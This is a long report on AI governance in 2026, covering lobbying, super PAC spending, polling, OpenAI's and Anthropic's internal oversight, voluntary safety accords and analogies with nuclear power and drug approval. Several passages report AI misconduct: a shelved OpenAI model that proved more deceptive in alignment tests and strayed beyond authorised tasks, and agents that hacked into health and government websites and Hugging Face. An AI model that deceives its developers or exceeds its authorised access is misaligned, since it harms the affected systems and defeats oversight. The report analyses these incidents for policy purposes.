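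The broadest measure of lobbying spending comes from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 for 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Its total for 2024, about $61 million, covered only seven companies, so the two figures don't show a trend. Large technology companies also had many reasons to lobby before ChatGPT existed. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was still the biggest spender among them in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

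These measures don't show what lobbyists asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and defence contracts, but a company can lobby for a rule as well as against one.

### Super PACs in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

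Public First, which wants stricter rules, formed a few months later to oppose it and aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) reports that the gift was for educating the public about AI policy.

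Meta concentrated on the states, and by February 2026 it had committed $65 million to groups that support state candidates of both parties who are friendly to the AI industry. State legislative races were a sensible target for a company worried about state laws, since they cost far less to contest than races for Congress.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the elections. The super PACs spent much less on congressional races. Molly White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) uses federal filings up to election day and counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Her total leaves out state races, and the super PAC Leading the Future still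 had just over $20 million after the elections.

Much of the advertising was not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The groups presumably wanted members of Congress from both parties to be grateful to them, and didn't expect AI policy to win votes.

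### Whether the money changed results

The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

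Leading the Future could claim that it had made an example of Bores. But his side spent almost twice as much on the race as the group did, and the seat still went to someone who wants AI regulation. A state legislator considering a similar law could see the result as either a warning or a reassurance.

The network was cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a strategy of backing winners, which earns goodwill and produces an impressive success rate. Crypto groups had done the same in 2024.

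The competitive race it spent most on was in South Carolina, where two of its committees put $4.8 million, by Stan's count, into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the Public First network spent $600,000 in Colorado against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, and that he lost.

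It is hard to tell from these results what the money did, because Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress. Graham might have lost by more without the help, and Evans might have lost anyway. Better evidence comes from experiments in which campaigns choose at random which voters to contact. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments and estimated that contact had, on average, about zero effect on voters' choices in American general elections. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't just choose their usual party. If AI money changed any results, it more likely did so in the primaries.

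Money can also influence politicians without changing an election result, because a member of Congress who fears a $10 million advertising campaign may quietly drop a bill. That threat is now less convincing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Does a divided industry leave policymakers room?

The two networks opposed each other, as Callander hoped AI companies would, and this made Leading the Future less intimidating. During 2026 the main federal bills also stopped overriding stronger state laws, which brought them closer to what Public First wanted. But Congress was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face and to voters' anger about data centres, so the division within the industry may have had little effect on the bills.

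The division is also probably less durable than the one Callander proposed, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers. Their disagreement depends largely on what their leaders believe, and it could end if either company replaced its leaders or if those leaders changed their views.

A large AI company's support for strict rules can also be self-interested. Like the big meatpackers of 1906, a leading AI developer can afford tests that would strain a smaller rival. Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block dangerous AI models. This is more persuasive than a call for paperwork because governments could use that power to block Anthropic's own products. Policymakers still need advice from people who don't work for AI companies.

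### Mulgan's seven moves

Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who once ran the British prime minister's policy unit, makes the strongest version of the case against the industry. In *The AI distraction playbook* (2026), he starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI's leaders have to describe it as a technology that will transform the world. But if they are even partly right, it is hard to believe that private companies should be the ones to guide it. Mulgan thinks they have avoided this conclusion with seven moves:

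1. **Distract.** They fund university ethics centres and model testing, usually in place of legislation.
2. **Amplify.** They talk about human extinction, which draws attention away from present harms such as bias and facial recognition.
3. **Mystify.** They promise abundance and near-magical intelligence instead of discussing concrete problems.
4. **Feint.** They call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
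5. **Co-opt.** They get their own people into influential positions and keep critics out.
6. **Threaten.** They warn governments that strict rules will drive away investment.
7. **Block.** They oppose any new institution that could challenge them.

"Amplify" is also popular with other critics. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts it with how tobacco companies played down the danger of their product and asked for more research.

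Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this charge in 2025. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different news headlines about AI. Some read about catastrophic risks, others about present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

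The legislative record would give Mulgan little support if he replied that he is more concerned with journalists and politicians, whose time is limited, than with how ordinary readers feel. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about present harms such as fake images. Fear of catastrophe also helped produce some of the few binding rules for frontier developers, including California's SB 53 and the European duties for models with systemic risk.

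"Feint" better describes OpenAI's record. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license powerful models. The next month *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In August 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047 and said regulation belonged at the national level. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, when no national law existed to replace them.

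OpenAI made some of these requests openly, and a company can honestly want a national regulator while opposing 50 state ones. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were his own, not the company's. The charge fits Anthropic less well because it publicly endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. But in 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove penalties from SB 1047 that could apply before any harm occurred. Those penalties would have made the bill more like approval before sale.

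Some of Mulgan's supporting claims need correcting. He writes that Spain's AI agency is the only institution in the EU that regulates AI, but the European Commission's AI Office also does. In an earlier version, *The AI distraction machine* (2026), he writes that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. That is about twice Issue One's total for one quarter, so it probably covers large technology companies' lobbying on every subject, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than $6 million.

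Mulgan is right that companies have often resisted institutions with real power over them. His account is less convincing if it implies a shared strategy, because the companies now disagree about what to ask for and have spent millions opposing each other.

### The case for a single national standard

The companies that want to override state laws have a serious argument. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. If 50 states require different tests and reports, a company may spend more on lawyers without making anything safer. OpenAI can afford this more easily than a firm with ten employees. The history of American securities law also supports the argument, because sellers could easily avoid state laws until Congress passed a national one.

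The industry's other main argument is that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents how executives have used this rivalry in newspaper advertisements and policy papers. The China argument is weaker than the one about conflicting rules, because a demanding national law could slow companies just as much. China has also required approval of public chatbots since 2023, yet its companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download.

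The case for replacing state AI laws with a national standard holds only if Congress actually sets one. The ban on state enforcement that the House passed in 2025 would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws. A national minimum that let states go further would still leave companies facing different rules. Congress could reduce this conflict by having states accept the same tests and reports while letting them impose their own penalties.

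### What people tell pollsters

Large majorities of Americans say they want AI regulated, even if that slows its development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities. 80% chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The rest were unsure.

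In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the results, published in April 2025, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far.

Two other surveys come closer to asking about a guardianship structure. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people and reported in 2025 that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable.

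When asked, people tend to say that a regulator should be able to prevent serious harm, but few have thought about the downsides. In polls about a particular bill, the wording can reverse the result. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce asked voters about SB 1047 after telling them that it could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and drive jobs out of the state. Fewer than a third supported it. A group that favoured regulation described the bill in terms of safety testing and found that a clear majority supported it.

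Public opinion had become more hostile to AI by late 2026. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents expressed fear or concern about the growth of AI. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

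### Why a majority may not get a law

The US government often doesn't adopt policies that most Americans support. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions that pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Once they accounted for the views of wealthy Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences seemed to make almost no difference.

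Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien disputed the second finding in 2017, pointing out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle-income group. The first finding is less controversial, and much of it has causes other than money. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and then the president can veto it. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, but the Senate bill to require them failed with 54 votes.

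Voters also choose candidates rather than policies. Someone who wants strict AI rules may care more about food prices or immigration and still vote for a candidate who does nothing about AI. An AI company will probably oppose a candidate who votes to delay its products. A majority can also want rules without agreeing on which ones. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to POGO, and roughly half aimed to reduce harms.

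The public does organise against data centres, because a new one affects a particular town, where residents can see it and blame it for noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Olson expected small groups like these residents, whose members each have a large stake, to succeed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped decide some important races. The risk that a frontier model will escape its tests or help someone attack a power grid is spread across everyone, so no town has a special reason to campaign about it. A politician who wants credit for standing up to AI companies can oppose a data centre without supporting a regulator for AI models.

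## Oversight that AI companies set up over themselves

No American regulator can stop an AI company from releasing a model, so most of the restraint on frontier AI in the United States comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each set up internal oversight before they had much revenue, to keep profit motives from controlling the technology. OpenAI's oversight is older and has changed several times as the company raised more money.

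### OpenAI, from charity to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that its researchers would not have to earn a return for investors. Its backers pledged $1 billion but donated only about $130 million, and training large models soon cost far more.

In March 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, created a company that could take outside investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would receive anything above that. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of the board's directors could own a stake in it. Microsoft became the company's main investor and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023.

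On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

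OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the board's firing of Sam Altman. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if the board tried to stop a dangerous model. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they could not enforce their decision because the staff could leave and Microsoft could employ them. An order from a public regulator would have applied at Microsoft too.

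### What the foundation can still do

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

That October, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

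The foundation can still appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not what shareholders would gain or lose.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk standards.
- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
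- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The committee has the power a guardianship structure needs, but its independence is doubtful. Most of the foundation's directors may also be directors of the company they oversee. The foundation would also lose a lot of money if OpenAI did badly. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $360 billion, though later investment may have reduced the foundation's share.

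This oversight is stronger than pure self-regulation because the attorneys general are independent and can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated these terms and is now suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust two years later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors.

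The trust has five seats, one vacant at the time of the filing. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; the head of a global health charity; the head of a national security think tank; and a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they appoint their own successors (*Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner, 2026).

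Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can give advice and replace the directors they chose, but they cannot halt a release themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

It has long been unclear who could overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a safeguard for investors that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement. The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. A critic on the website AI Lab Watch replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything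 stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

When Anthropic went public, its seven founders gained a jointly held special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Employees have another special class of shares, with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

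If that is right, the trust is not fully independent of the people who profit from Anthropic. But removing the founders' power over it would create a different problem, because the trustees choose their own successors and the public cannot dismiss them. Dahl objected to guardians for this reason.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Zinner reports that the company sold nearly $120 billion of stock, including a private sale to its suppliers and partners, and kept about $117 billion after costs and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

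New shareholders have almost no formal influence over Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that the company warned them they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Most shares held by Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, have no votes. So investors cannot dismiss Anthropic's directors for delaying a product.

Anthropic's bills could put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. According to Zinner, the company has agreed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year, which is less than the payments due in those twelve months. The money from the share sale would cover the payments, so Anthropic can afford to delay a model by a few months, but a pause of several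 years would be much harder.

Employees could also resist a long pause. Many own shares they can now sell, and they would lose money if a pause lowered the share price. In 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that employees can have a lot of influence without a vote on the board.

A stock market listing has one clear advantage for oversight. Securities law made Anthropic describe its governance, debts and risks in far more detail than it had before, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

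OpenAI has put off its own listing. According to Basu, Altman said in September 2026 that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private would let it avoid public investors' reactions to each quarter's results, but it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want a return too. If OpenAI went public, the foundation would keep its right to appoint the directors unless the company changed those terms, and the attorneys general would get advance notice of a major change.

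### Delayed models and a delayed training run

Both companies gave up some revenue for safety in late 2026. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

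OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a product when no law makes it do so. Other evidence from the same week suggests that the company's safety standards can also give way to a deadline. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff's safety concerns some months before the attack on Hugging Face. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that employees had warned that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests, and were told that the tests had to keep to the release schedule.

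On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

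The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's competitors are still training models and its own smaller experiments continue. The estimate comes from a model and doesn't count any benefit from better security. But it suggests that one company can make its own products safer without giving governments much more time to prepare.

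Anthropic seems to agree. As Mowshowitz reads the share filing, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would slow down substantially only if the whole industry slowed down too. The six-week delay went a little further than that.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

A joint pledge could solve this problem if every important developer signed and kept it. Companies signed two in the autumn of 2026. President Trump called the first, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "morally binding", and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

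| | White House accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and several smaller firms |
| Governments | United States | France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and others |
| Companies' main duties | Monitor models during training and use; check that the controls work; fix problems | Disclose capabilities and known risks; be able to shut models down, even during training |
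| Auditors | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| Who gets the results | A committee of the company's own board | The public, except for sensitive findings |
| Penalties | None | None |

Accounts of who signed the Paris Call differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six countries and ten companies. In both accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both pledges. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.

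The Paris text also commits its signatories to comply strictly, under the oversight of national authorities, with safety standards those authorities have set or recognised. This could matter in Europe, where the AI Act already binds developers, but it adds nothing in a country whose authorities have set no standards.

The White House accord is more specific about how a company should organise its checks. One team runs the controls, a second internal team tests them, an outside auditor tests them again, and independent directors hear from all three. The accord also mentions the risk that a model will hack into systems, something OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently experienced. But it does not specify which test results should stop a release.

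The signatories' best argument is that companies can start audits now, while Congress may take years to agree on a law. The accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. British fertility treatment is a good precedent for Amodei's view. A voluntary body inspected clinics for six years before Parliament created a regulator with legal powers.

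Görgen objects that under the accord no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish anyone. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord, but did not say what they would be. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*), but did not define its powers. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth".

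Recent incidents support the critics. According to Görgen, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Australia's public health system in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and later left the case off its published list of incidents. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, discovered that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. Under the accord, an auditor might find such incidents sooner, but the company's directors would still decide whether to tell anyone.

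The pledges may have some indirect legal force. If a company promises the public that it will audit its models and then doesn't, a state attorney general could sue, arguing that it deceived its customers. But the promises are vague enough to make such a lawsuit difficult.

### What made self-regulation work in nuclear power

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, since July 2026. Görgen reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 and that it would decide how companies report incidents. The nuclear industry has run a similar body for more than four decades.

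American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO tells the industry's chief executives the grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

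In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that INPO depended on the public regulator. His main example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's directors that senior management was to blame, and the chairman and president soon left.

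Even INPO and the regulator together can miss a serious danger. Neither noticed that acid was eating through the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers found the damage in 2002, the acid had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Utilities also had two reasons to cooperate that AI companies mostly lack. They rarely competed for the same customers, so they lost little by sharing safety information. They also expected another bad accident to turn the public against every reactor in the country, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other. An AI disaster might also lead to strict rules for every developer, but after a smaller failure at OpenAI, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google.

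To copy what worked at INPO, an AI standards body would need inspectors with access to unreleased models and internal tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A bad grade would need to have consequences for the company, perhaps through its insurance. The body would also need to pass its findings to a regulator that could stop a model, as the European Commission can.

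The order of events was also different in nuclear power. For 33 years before the utilities created INPO, the United States had a public body that could close a reactor, so the industry was adding its own inspections to existing public oversight. American AI companies are setting up their own oversight without such a body.

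## Studies that compare AI with earlier technologies

INPO's record is a guide for AI only to the extent that AI companies resemble electric utilities. Every lesson from an older industry has the same limit, and several researchers have studied how far such lessons apply to AI. Many of them compare AI with nuclear technology.

### Forty-three nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that mentioned AI alongside terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their references. The review includes only works that discuss a real nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI.

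The works deal with four problems:

- How societies first try to control a powerful technology. One study notes that Soviet spies got into the atomic bomb project, and concludes that an AI developer could not keep its lead secret for long enough to leave safety work until the end.
- How rival states avoid disaster. One proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, so that each power holds back because the others could sabotage its AI systems.
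- Which international bodies could help. Many of these works discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most stress its limits.
- How a country can regulate safety at home. This newer and more optimistic group borrows the nuclear industry's rule that an operator must show its risks are below a set limit.

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons say that a bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI is software with thousands of uses, which private companies build and anyone can copy. Governments also agreed about the danger after Hiroshima but do not agree about AI. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison has three uses that don't require close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence. It shows mistakes to avoid, such as offering rivals a plan like Baruch's, which seemed to lock in the American lead. It also makes bold policies easier to discuss, because governments once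 seriously considered international ownership of uranium mines.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, because similarities count as lessons to copy and differences count as warnings. The review also excluded works that made no recommendations, some of which might have found nothing to learn. It is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of whether the resulting policies would work.

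The most concrete proposal in these works is to track advanced computer chips as inspectors track uranium. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make these chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it.

### The internet and the case for light rules

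Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with four technologies that people already propose as models. Three themes recur in it. Rules last when the people affected keep agreeing on their purpose, physical things are easier to control than information, and governments need to work with private developers. The technologies differ in ways that affect control:

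| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that officials can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The internet is the best example for people who want light regulation. The US government paid for the early research and was an important first customer, but it let engineers experiment and set their own technical standards. In 1995 it handed the main network over to private companies. People could then start an online shop or a search engine without asking a regulator, and no regulator in 1995 could have predicted which services would succeed. Vermeer suggests the internet may be a best case for development led by private companies.

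However, the government owned the main network before there was much money to be made and had barred most purely commercial traffic from it. It could have attached conditions when it let companies take over, but it chose to give up that power. The internet posed no obvious threat to human safety at first, whereas people have worried about dangerous AI from the start. Some of the internet's drawbacks appeared only later. For example, a different design for the system that looks up web addresses might have made censorship harder. Vermeer declines to say whether more government control would have been better, and there is no way to test it. The case supports light rules for AI uses that can do little damage, but it offers almost no evidence about a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

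Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, shows how early control can go wrong. Until the 1970s almost nobody outside government used it. When academics invented a form suited to commerce, American intelligence officials tried to stop it from spreading, and for two decades the government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Determined users abroad got it anyway. American software companies probably lost sales, and engineers built deliberately weak options into technical standards to satisfy the rules. In 2023, researchers were still finding security holes linked to such options in radio systems used by emergency services.

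The government therefore had control before the market existed, and the result was poor. Its officials were independent of the industry, but they wanted weak encryption so that they could read other people's messages. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it needed to test bombs. Early oversight can fail because of the overseer's own interests, even if no company has captured it.

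### An approval system for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already worked out such a system in detail, mostly by adapting the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would control each stage:

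1. The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Only models above 10^26 operations normally go further.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, its expected abilities and its protection against theft. Training can't begin until the agency agrees.
3. During training, the two sides draw up a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one.
4. The developer runs the experiments and the agency checks them. If the model passes, the agency sets the conditions for its release.
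5. After release, the agency inspects the developer, collects reports of incidents and can withdraw its approval.

*Certified Safe* cites aviation's record as encouraging because only two people died on American commercial flights between 2010 and the time of writing. That count leaves out the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after Boeing misled it about a flight-control system.

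The proposal grades twelve obstacles to its own plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. These five are secret use of a model inside the company, the difficulty of listing every safety requirement, the difficulty of proving that a model meets them, the declining usefulness of the computation threshold, and the risk of slowing American companies.

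Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the history of the FDA's reputation, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* They thought simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. Harm may also spread far beyond the customer, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They did not rule out approval, but expected regulators to need better tests and experience with other rules first.

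Drug approval depends on four conditions, and AI meets each of them only partly.

A tablet contains the same compound for decades, but developers update their AI models often and other companies modify them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that if models needed approval, major changes could require it again, as they can for medicines. But a model can also become more capable without being changed. When researchers discovered that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, every sufficiently capable model got better at once. A regulator would have to reconsider approvals when people found better ways to use a model, as well as when its developer altered it.

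The FDA weighs a drug's side effects against its benefits for patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to judge it by. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules for whole models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because the models' uses have no common purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) similarly points out that many risks depend on where people use a system. This reasoning is persuasive for software that screens job applicants, which an employment regulator could judge better than an AI agency could, but less so for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, since that ability is dangerous in almost any setting. An AI agency could therefore test for a few severe dangers and leave ordinary uses to other regulators, though it would still have no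 single benefit to weigh against the danger.

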